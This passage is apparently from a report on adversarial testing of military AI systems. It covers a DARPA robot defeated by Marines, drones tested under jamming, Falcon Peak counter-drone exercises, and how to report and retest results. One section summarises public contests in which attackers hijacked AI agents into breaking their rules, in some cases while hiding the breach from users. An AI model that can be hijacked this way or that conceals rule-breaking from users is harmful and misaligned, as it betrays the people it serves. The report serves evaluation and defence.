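Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes a far smaller trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in DARPA's Squad X programme were developing a robot that could detect people. For six days, Marines walked around it while the engineers improved its software. On the seventh day, the engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected.

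All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The account omits the other three Marines' methods. The software was trained on people walking, and these Marines moved and looked different from them.

The Marines chose their tactics independently of the engineers, after watching the robot for almost a week. They understood what the robot was meant to detect and needed no technical knowledge to defeat it. In these respects, the trial was a better opposing-force test than many expensive ones.

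The eight attempts were not independent, because some Marines worked in pairs and all of them faced the same robot on the same day. Their success therefore doesn't rule out a true success rate below about 63 per cent, as eight successes in eight independent attempts normally would. The trial in effect tested a handful of tactics once each. It also lacks a published comparison. Scharre gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally, though the robot presumably detected them, since the challenge would otherwise have been pointless.

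Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre this story. There is little reason to doubt the main facts, but a recollection is a weaker source than a test report with logs. The story is good evidence that one prototype had learned to recognize too narrow a range of human appearances, but it can't be used to estimate how often a detector trained on a much wider range of people and movements would fail.

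### Attack drones under jamming in Alaska

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days testing drones on a remote army range in Alaska. Five companies brought drones or radios, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025). Soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division tried to jam them.

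The test centred on two long-range attack drones, one from AV (formerly AeroVironment) and the other from Dragoon, an Arizona start-up. Each had to find a target and crash into it without satellite navigation or a human operator. The companies were among four finalists DIU had chosen from more than 100 applicants. The other two were Ukrainian and were testing in Ukraine.

The companies knew that the soldiers would try to disrupt both navigation and radio control. None of the published accounts mentions an attack plan that organisers withheld from them. DIU also wanted to see whether the companies could fix problems overnight and return with improved drones, so the drones changed throughout the test. Earlier results were of little use for predicting what would happen, because most of the companies' systems had never flown outside a laboratory.

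Both drones did badly. Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that AV's first one failed to launch. Another reached its target using GPS, but none hit a target once the soldiers had blocked GPS, even though the design was not supposed to rely on satellites for navigation. One crashed into a mountain near the soldiers.

Dragoon had engine trouble and then navigation problems, and one of its drones flew past the target and burned. On the last day, its drone recognised and hit an armoured personnel carrier. The organisers counted this as a success, although it was the wrong vehicle. A buyer would want to know both that the recognition and attack software worked and that the drone may still endanger its own side.

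Much of the jamming did not work either. The soldiers set up six tall jammers on a mountaintop, which at first had hardly any effect. C4ISRNET reports that some of the unit's equipment was more than 20 years old and intended for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It could not follow modern radios that change frequency. The soldiers also had a large hand-held device for stopping drones, but nobody used it, and one man told Stockman that it had never worked.

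The opposing force improved over the four days. By the end of the second day, the test had moved from attacking the drones' control links to jamming satellite navigation, which suited the old equipment better. By the fourth, the soldiers had learned which devices worked best. Even then, Scott Smith, the officer responsible for the division's jamming, thought the equipment fell short against the latest technology. A 2021 National Academies report, quoted by C4ISRNET, found a similar problem beyond Alaska, with most of the Pentagon's electronic-warfare tests "run against old threat systems".

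The test therefore combined unready drones with a weak but improving opponent. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, told Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) that jamming and software bugs interacted in complex ways, and he declined to blame the failures on any one cause before his team had analysed the data. A buyer cannot judge a drone's resistance to jamming from a failed launch or a faulty engine. The contrast between AV's flights with and without GPS is the best public evidence that the jamming mattered, but the organisers have not published the number of flights of each kind, and AV was working on its drone between them.

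A small drone from Neros did much better. The company, which later won the close-quarters ranking in the second Gauntlet, was testing a radio that switched frequency whenever the soldiers tried to jam it, and the drone hovered about three metres above their heads. Neros had an office in Ukraine and was supplying drones there, so it had faced more demanding opponents before. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the same jammers were having little effect on anything in the first days, and hovering is much easier than finding and striking a distant target.

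### Falcon Peak and the defence against drones

Falcon Peak, a series of exercises run by US Northern Command, tests defences such as radars, cameras, jammers and interceptor drones against an opposing force that flies small drones at them.

The first event took place in Colorado in October 2024. A year later, Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, told reporters that the defences had been good at detecting drones, fair at tracking them and poor at stopping them, especially when they relied on methods such as jamming (Breaking Defense, *With daily drone incursions over bases, NORTHCOM takes aim through Falcon Peak*, 2025).

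For the second event, at a Florida air base in September 2025, soldiers from the 10th Special Forces Group flew the enemy drones. They copied the flight patterns of real threats, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US military exercise focuses on defeating small drones*, and about 16 companies and defence organisations tried to stop the drones. Northern Command ran hundreds of simulated incursions. The hardest involved several drones at once and drones that navigated without sending out signals, which makes them invisible to sensors that detect radio signals. A test official said only that the defenders had succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

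Guillot reported significant improvement in detecting, tracking and stopping drones. That may well be right, but the two events are hard to compare because the second took place at a different site and Guillot had shifted its focus to interceptors that hit a drone with little risk to bystanders. Better results might mean that jamming had improved, that interceptors worked where jamming had not, or that the Florida drones were easier to stop.

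The fourth event, Falcon Peak 26.2, lasted about a month and ended on 25 September 2026. It took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where conditions resemble much of the Mexican border. The drones came from the Pentagon's two smallest size classes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Begins Falcon Peak Counter-Drone Experiment With Focus On Southern Border*. At least 20 companies took part, grouped by whether they supplied interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons, or sensors.

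*What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the companies had between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. If each company had that many, the sample was respectable for a field test but still small. A company that stopped all 15 drones could be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate was below about 18 per cent. With 30 out of 30, the limit would be about 10 per cent. An air base that faces dozens of drones in one night would need a much lower failure rate than either result could establish.

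The 2026 event improved on earlier ones because testers measured the same things for every company, following common standards for testing anti-drone systems that the Pentagon had adopted earlier that year. Matt Ross, who directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, said this allowed comparisons between systems. According to *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), his staff store the data centrally and use AI agents to search and rank it. Ross gave the example of asking for the best radar within a certain price among everything tested in the past ten years. Most of those tests predate the standards, so such a ranking would partly reflect how each system was tested.

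Every company also had to feed its data into Lattice, command software made by the defence company Anduril. A shared system makes the equipment easier to combine later, and a buyer needs to know whether a radar will work with it. But the shared system adds another possible cause of failure. If a radar detects a drone but the data never reaches the interceptor, testers should record the detection and the failed transfer separately, or a good radar may lose points for a fault in the connection.

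Falcon Peak combines developmental testing with purchasing, which the Pentagon usually keeps separate. Companies get quick feedback and repair their equipment during the event, as they would in developmental testing. Ross also planned to buy some of the products, with decisions expected within days. That schedule rewards companies for taking part at their own expense and gets equipment to troops quickly, but buyers may be relying on results from a system that changed halfway through.

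The task force will share the results with the armed services and other federal agencies, but it has not announced success rates for the companies. Leaders reported 378 detections, 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one captured drone "on the border" over the month, according to Emery (2026), in *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*. These figures appear to describe real activity at the border rather than performance in the trial, so dividing 12 engagements by 378 detections to get 3 per cent would not give a meaningful success rate.

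The desert site also limits how widely the results apply. Jason Rueschhoff, Northern Command's director of operations, said that the desert had few buildings or radars to interfere with the equipment and that the next event will take place in a city (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). Clutter and the danger to people below could change which products do best there, so a buyer who has to protect a base in a town should give less weight to a win at Yuma.

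### Public contests to hijack AI agents

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan, supported by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, invited the public to attack AI agents. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get an agent to break a rule it had been given. The contest covered 22 leading models in 44 scenarios, such as ones where an agent handles private records or makes payments. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

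In a month-long competition, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack AI models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The developers knew the general kinds of attack to expect but could not foresee what so many people would try, and prizes gave participants a reason to keep trying. Few field trials could afford an opposing force a hundredth of that size.

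About 3.3 per cent of attempts succeeded overall. Even at that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The results were broadly in line with this, as attackers could make most models break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

The 3.3 per cent also doesn't measure how often agents would fail in ordinary use. Participants ranged from beginners to experts and chose their own targets. Someone who had found a working attack could reuse it elsewhere, while someone else might spend hours on attacks that had little chance of working. A buyer would learn much more from the number of attempts needed to break a given model than from the average over all participants.

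These results fit the US institute's agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025, in which newly written attacks succeeded far more often than known ones. The contest extended that finding from one model to 22. It mostly confirmed what specialists already suspected, but would have been more surprising to anyone who had relied on models' scores against published attacks.

Gray Swan's next large contest, the one CAISI reported on, focused on agent hijacking. Attackers also had to keep the agent from revealing to its user that anything was wrong. In the full results, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

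With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success against the first model and would almost certainly succeed against the second. Both models are now out of date, so the ranking is little help in choosing an agent today. But the gap between them shows that developers can make agents considerably harder to hijack, though nobody has yet made one that withstands every attacker.

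The attackers' average success rate in the second contest was about 3.2 per cent, almost the same as in the first. The similar rates do not show whether agents improved, because the second contest used different models and set the attackers a harder task. Zhou and colleagues' automated attack services had higher success rates, but these are not comparable either because the services attacked complete applications. Measuring a trend reliably would require new attackers to spend the same effort on old and new models under the same rules.

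### Where the trials changed the earlier picture

| Trial | What developers could not foresee | Published sample | Effect on the earlier picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight | The human's flying and rivals' latest changes | 5 fights against a human | Improved it, but only in simulation |
| KataGo | How the new program would attack | Win rate above 97 per cent | Overturned it |
| Detection robot | The Marines' tactics | 8 approaches | Overturned it for one prototype |
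| Alaska drones | No withheld plan reported | No count of flights | Left it uncertain |
| Falcon Peak 26.2 | No withheld plan reported | 15 to 30 chances, without scores | Left it uncertain to outsiders |
| AI agents, 2025 | The participants' attacks | 1.8 million attempts | Confirmed that new attacks often work |

In both trials that overturned the earlier conclusions, the system stayed the same while its opponents looked for a weakness, and the opponents had time to study it first. KataGo's attackers had a copy to practise on, and the Marines had six days beside the robot. In Alaska, the soldiers were still finding out which of their jammers worked. A stronger opposing force might have stopped both drones on every flight, or the companies' own bugs might have caused every failure.

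Selective reporting could also produce this pattern. People retell how a superhuman program lost to amateurs' tactics, but a trial in which attackers tried for a week and failed may go unpublished because it makes a dull article. Armies also have reasons to keep their failures secret. The published cases are therefore good evidence that particular weaknesses exist, but they don't reliably indicate how common those weaknesses are.

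The Marines' victory is probably the most over-reported of the six. Eight approaches to one prototype, after less than a week of training, are too little evidence that a cardboard box can defeat military AI, as popular versions tend to claim. The trial is still valuable because it revealed a problem that an ordinary test with more Marines walking would not have revealed.

Several reports about the Alaska test were inaccurate. DroneXL's *US drones stumble in Alaska* (2025) blamed the crashes on jamming, although Emeneker had said it was too early to tell. The first version of the *Defense News* article identified AV's drone as the Red Dragon, which the company had launched a month before the test. AV had actually brought a prototype with experimental software, and an editor's note later corrected the description. A republished copy, Albon's *Jammed and confused* (2025), keeps the original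 wording, so readers could easily attribute the crash to a product that never flew there. The Bulgarian news site Fakti, in its article *The New York Times* (2025), claimed that the United States was "defenseless in drone warfare". A four-day test of a few prototypes could not establish that, though Emeneker did think the country was far behind.

People exaggerate successes too. They usually cite the 5–0 score in AlphaDogfight as an example of AI defeating a top fighter pilot, often without mentioning that the AI had perfect information and the fights took place in a simulator. Later flights have made it more plausible that AI can defeat top pilots, but none has publicly repeated the score.

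The Go result has held up best. Researchers repeated it against improved programs, humans reproduced it by hand, and anyone with enough computing power could rerun the games behind the reported win rate.

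## Reporting the result, fixing the system and testing again

After the Alaska test, some news outlets judged American drones in general by the failures of a few prototypes. A test authority can make that harder by stating exactly what it tested and against whom.

### Wording the result

A useful statement of the result identifies the system, the opposing force, its access level, its effort and the conditions. For the ammunition vehicle, it might read:

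> Version 4.2 of the vehicle's software completed 16 of 20 missions under attack and 19 of 20 without attack. Each mission was a ten-kilometre delivery in dry weather, with a 45-minute time limit. The opposing force had six members and no access to the software. It spent four months and $1 million preparing. The rules let it place objects near the course and jam satellite navigation. It did not attack the command link or the training data.

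Without the version number, a buyer might assume the result also covers next spring's update. Leaving out the access level or the untested attacks would also make the result look broader than it is. The summary should also give the uncertainty, because many people will read only the summary. With 16 successes in 20 independent runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent.

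Claims tend to grow when somebody shortens them for a press release or a briefing:

| Claim that goes too far | Claim the trial supports |
|---|---|
| The vehicle resists jamming | It completed 16 of 20 missions with satellite navigation jammed at the stated power |
| Attackers cannot break in | Six people without the source code did not break in during five days |
| The developer has fixed the fault | The attack that stopped the vehicle on 14 of 20 runs in June stopped it on two of 20 in October |
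| Decoys defeat the vehicle | One kind of decoy stopped it on 14 of 20 runs in low sun |

The last row shows that people can exaggerate a failure as easily as a success. If a vehicle failed against one decoy, its developer can fairly object to a headline saying that it fails against decoys in general.

A record of the limits should also accompany the software when it changes hands. The US manual on testing military AI requires a "model card", which DoD defines as a short document describing what a model can do and where it performs badly. Adding the full statement of the trial result to the card would help a later buyer who never sees the test report.

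### Why a failure proves more than a pass

Once testers have repeated a decoy's effect and ruled out a breakdown as the cause, the failure still counts however many other runs succeed. Even a system that passes may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody tried.

A pass should reassure a buyer more if the attackers were likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious weakness. If the attackers would find it 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If they would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still 41 per cent. The test authority can roughly estimate the attackers' ability to find weaknesses by planting flaws in a practice vehicle.

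Even a strong team may test for the wrong threats. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. For example, a team that expects jamming may spend its whole week on it while the real enemy prepares decoys.

A failure doesn't settle the buyer's decision either, because it doesn't show how often the enemy would find the weakness or whether troops could work around it. If a decoy fools a vehicle only when the sun is low, an army might still buy the vehicle and use it at midday.

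### When a pass is enough to buy or deploy

A pass is good evidence for buying the vehicle if the opposing force was at least as capable as the expected enemy and had as much time and access. The evidence is stronger if the army will use the vehicle in conditions like those of the trial. An army defending a desert base against a poorly equipped militia can reasonably rely on a pass in the desert against a professional red team. The same pass would be weak evidence for sending the vehicle into a city against a large modern army.

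An army should also want stronger evidence before making a larger commitment. If it buys 20 vehicles for one base, it can withdraw them when something goes wrong, but if it buys 2,000 and gets rid of its old trucks, it can't easily reverse the decision.

Buyers should also compare the vehicle with what it would replace. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) accepts that developers may sometimes argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. If human drivers would complete half of their missions against the same opposing force, a vehicle that completes 80 per cent may be worth buying despite its weaknesses. To make that comparison, testers have to run the attacks against human drivers as well.

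However, human drivers make different mistakes from one another, whereas one attack might stop every vehicle running the same software on the same day. An army that can survive losing a fifth of its deliveries each week may not survive losing all of them in one morning. It should therefore keep some trucks that do not depend on the software, even if the new vehicle does better on average.

The guidebook recommends documenting the acceptable risk before deployment. Documenting it before the trial would be better still, because a buyer who sets the pass mark after seeing 16 successes in 20 runs may choose 80 per cent to fit the result rather than the army's needs.

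### What to tell the developer, the buyer and the public

Once the last run is over, the test authority has to decide how much of the withheld information to release. A reasonable division would be:

| Information | Developer | Buyer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall result | All of its own runs | All runs by every contractor | Success rates and number of runs, with and without attacks |
| Attacks that worked | How they worked, with recordings | The same, plus their cost | General kind |
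| Attacks that failed | General kind, if testers may reuse them | Full details | General kind |
| Unused attacks | Nothing | Number and general kinds | Nothing |
| Excluded runs | Its own, with reasons | All, with reasons | Number and general reasons |

The buyer also has to warn the people who will use the vehicle. A crew that knows about the decoy can choose another route or ask somebody to check the road, even if the software fix is a year away.

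The strongest reason to tell the developer about a weakness is that an enemy may find it independently. Withholding it leaves the army's own vehicles exposed and does not stop the enemy from looking for it. The repair also needs funding, which SABER does not provide, so a buyer needs a separate budget for it.

But a government may also want to use the attack against an enemy's systems. When a bidder asked whether SABER would consider ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". An attack that works on an American drone may also work on a foreign one with a similar sensor or model. If the developer publishes a fix, the enemy can copy it, and even an unexplained software update may help a skilled engineer work out what was wrong.

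Disclosing an attack to developers also makes it less useful in future tests, which is a particular problem for a programme like SABER that is meant to produce a reusable toolkit. But the test authority can pay for new attacks much more easily than an army can replace a lost convoy. Planning to use the attack against an enemy is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it justifies limiting disclosure to a few cleared engineers rather than telling nobody.

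Publishing technical details is harder to justify while the weakness remains. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. An army may need much longer to retrain a model, test it again and update vehicles abroad. During that time, the test authority can privately warn other developers who use the same sensor or model. It should also set a date to review whether the details still need to be secret, because otherwise nobody has much reason to release them.

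The public still needs the overall result. Taxpayers and legislators can judge a purchase from the success rates, the number of runs and the strength of the opposing force, and publishing these would not show an enemy how to reproduce an attack. The enemy might learn that the vehicle has a weakness, but would probably assume that anyway. If the government publishes only successes, outsiders will have good reason to doubt them.

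### Retesting after a fix

Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem a red team finds, ranking it by risk, repairing it and checking that the repair has not caused new problems. They warn that without these steps, red teaming becomes "a performative exercise".

The first check is to repeat the attack that worked. It becomes a regression test once the developer knows about it, showing whether an old fault has returned. Testers should run it on every later version, since a model can lose an old ability while learning a new one. But it no longer measures robustness, because the developer may have built a defence against that one attack.

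Suppose the vehicle completed only six of 20 runs under the original attack. The developer retrains the software, and the new version completes 18 of 20. The opposing force then tries 20 new attacks, once each, and the vehicle completes nine runs. The testers have also kept a copy of the old software, and under the same 20 new attacks it completes seven:

| Software | Original attack | New attacks |
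|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| After the fix | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Improvement | 60 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

Most of the gain is specific to the original attack. If the repaired vehicle were equally good against the original attack and the new ones, a gap as large as 18 to nine would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But the improvement from seven to nine could easily be luck. The developer has repaired the known fault but has little evidence that the repair made the vehicle more robust.

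Testing the old software against the new attacks is important for measuring the effect of the fix. Without that test, the testers might compare the nine successes with the original six and credit the fix with all three extra successes. But the opposing force probably reported the original attack because it worked unusually well, and even an unrepaired vehicle would tend to do better against an average new attack than against one of the best.

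The opposing force can draw the new attacks from a reserve it prepared before the fix, or it can study the repaired vehicle and write more. Reserve attacks show how well the repair protects against other attacks that already existed. Attacks written afterwards show how the vehicle would fare once an enemy had studied the repair, and they are usually harder to withstand. Go programs whose defences stopped the known attacks still lost most of their games against newly trained attackers. The test authority should report the results for the two kinds separately and state how much effort went into each.

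The developer can also use the 11 successful new attacks to decide what to fix. If nine of them depend on low sun, the problem is probably the camera or its training data, and fixing that may stop many attacks at once. If the 11 have nothing in common, the developer may need a different sensor or a slower, more cautious vehicle.

Each retest uses up attacks. An opposing force with 60 unused attacks can run three tests of 20 attacks each before it has to write more, or fewer tests if changes to the vehicle make some attacks outdated. Buyers should include the cost of writing new attacks in the maintenance budget from the start.

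### What the American and British rules require

The main US rules are in the 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it does not cover AI pilots that learn by trial and error. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official Department of War list with entries up to 10 July 2026, still includes the manual and records no changes to it, so the exclusion still applied then.

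For the systems it covers, the manual requires survivability tests to include techniques for attacking AI, such as corrupting its data or giving it misleading inputs. The testers' secret dataset should grow over time. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Plans must identify the metrics that testers will measure again as the system and the threat change. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly.

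According to the manual, training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. A developer who retrains the vehicle to recognise one decoy may therefore change its behaviour in other situations, so testers should treat the retrained vehicle as a new version even if the training data has barely changed.

The British directive, which the Ministry of Defence describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI, separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. They must keep separate data for verification, and a separate team uses it to check the model. They must test the system across its approved operating conditions, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. Their security analysis must consider an adversary who misleads the AI or corrupts its training data. But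 collecting the verification data separately from the training data is only a "should", so a team can comply by splitting one dataset, which may leave the same gaps in both parts.

In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It also promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due around November 2026. *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams, produced with the ministry's science laboratory, says that a second part contains more detailed guidance but is not publicly available.

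The American and British testing rules focus much more on independent data than on independent opponents. Neither requires a live opposing force whose attack plan stays hidden from the developer. A programme could meet many of the requirements with a good secret dataset and a list of standard attacks, without facing an opponent who adapts.

The US guidebook, which is advisory, goes further and recommends continuous monitoring of systems in service, along with dedicated red teams to attack them. It argues that complete testing beforehand is often impossible because the systems are so complex and many serious failures are very rare. Red-team tests can disrupt operations and cost money every year, but they let the army look for weaknesses that appear only after months of real use. GAO also made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon after finding that leading companies get complex products to market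 quickly by testing repeatedly during development.

This advice may be hard to follow. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small share of more than 300. But a retest that depends on monitoring will not happen if nobody monitors the system. The Pentagon's testing office, short of staff since the 2025 cuts, may also struggle to supervise repeated tests.

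### Pairing trials with benchmarks

A repair can make a vehicle worse at ordinary driving, and a short trial may miss the decline. Suppose retraining a vehicle to resist decoys also makes it stop for harmless shadows, and its success rate without attacks falls from 95 to 85 per cent. In 20 undisturbed field runs, it would succeed about 17 times instead of 19, which could easily be bad luck. On a benchmark of 500 simulated routes, it would succeed about 425 times instead of 475, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance.

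Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. If p is the share of missions under attack, the repair gains 60p percentage points against the original attack and loses 10(1 − p) on undisturbed missions, so it helps overall only if the enemy attacks more than one mission in seven. If the enemy switches to new attacks, against which the repair gained only ten points, that share must exceed half. An army needs both the trial and the benchmark to make this calculation.

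It makes sense to run the benchmark first. A vehicle that gets lost on a fifth of simulated routes is not ready for an expensive week with an opposing force, because the force would spend much of that week waiting for a crew to recover the vehicle. Developers can also use the benchmark to compare many versions overnight and pick the best one for the range.

The developer can then use the trial's findings to improve the benchmark. When the opposing force finds that low sun makes the vehicle misread the ground, the developer can add hundreds of simulated routes with low sun and run them after every update. The simulator has to reproduce the failure first. Otherwise, a version that passes in simulation may still stop on the real road. Over several years, the benchmark will cover more of the weaknesses that earlier opponents found, so the next opposing force can look for others.

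A vehicle that scores 98 per cent on the benchmark but fails most attacked runs probably has a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test. If a vehicle scores poorly on the benchmark but gets past the opposing force, the attackers may have been weak, or the course may have been easier than the simulated routes. Testers can check by running the vehicle on the same course without attacks and by bringing in a second team of attackers. A buyer should wait for those results before discounting the low benchmark score.
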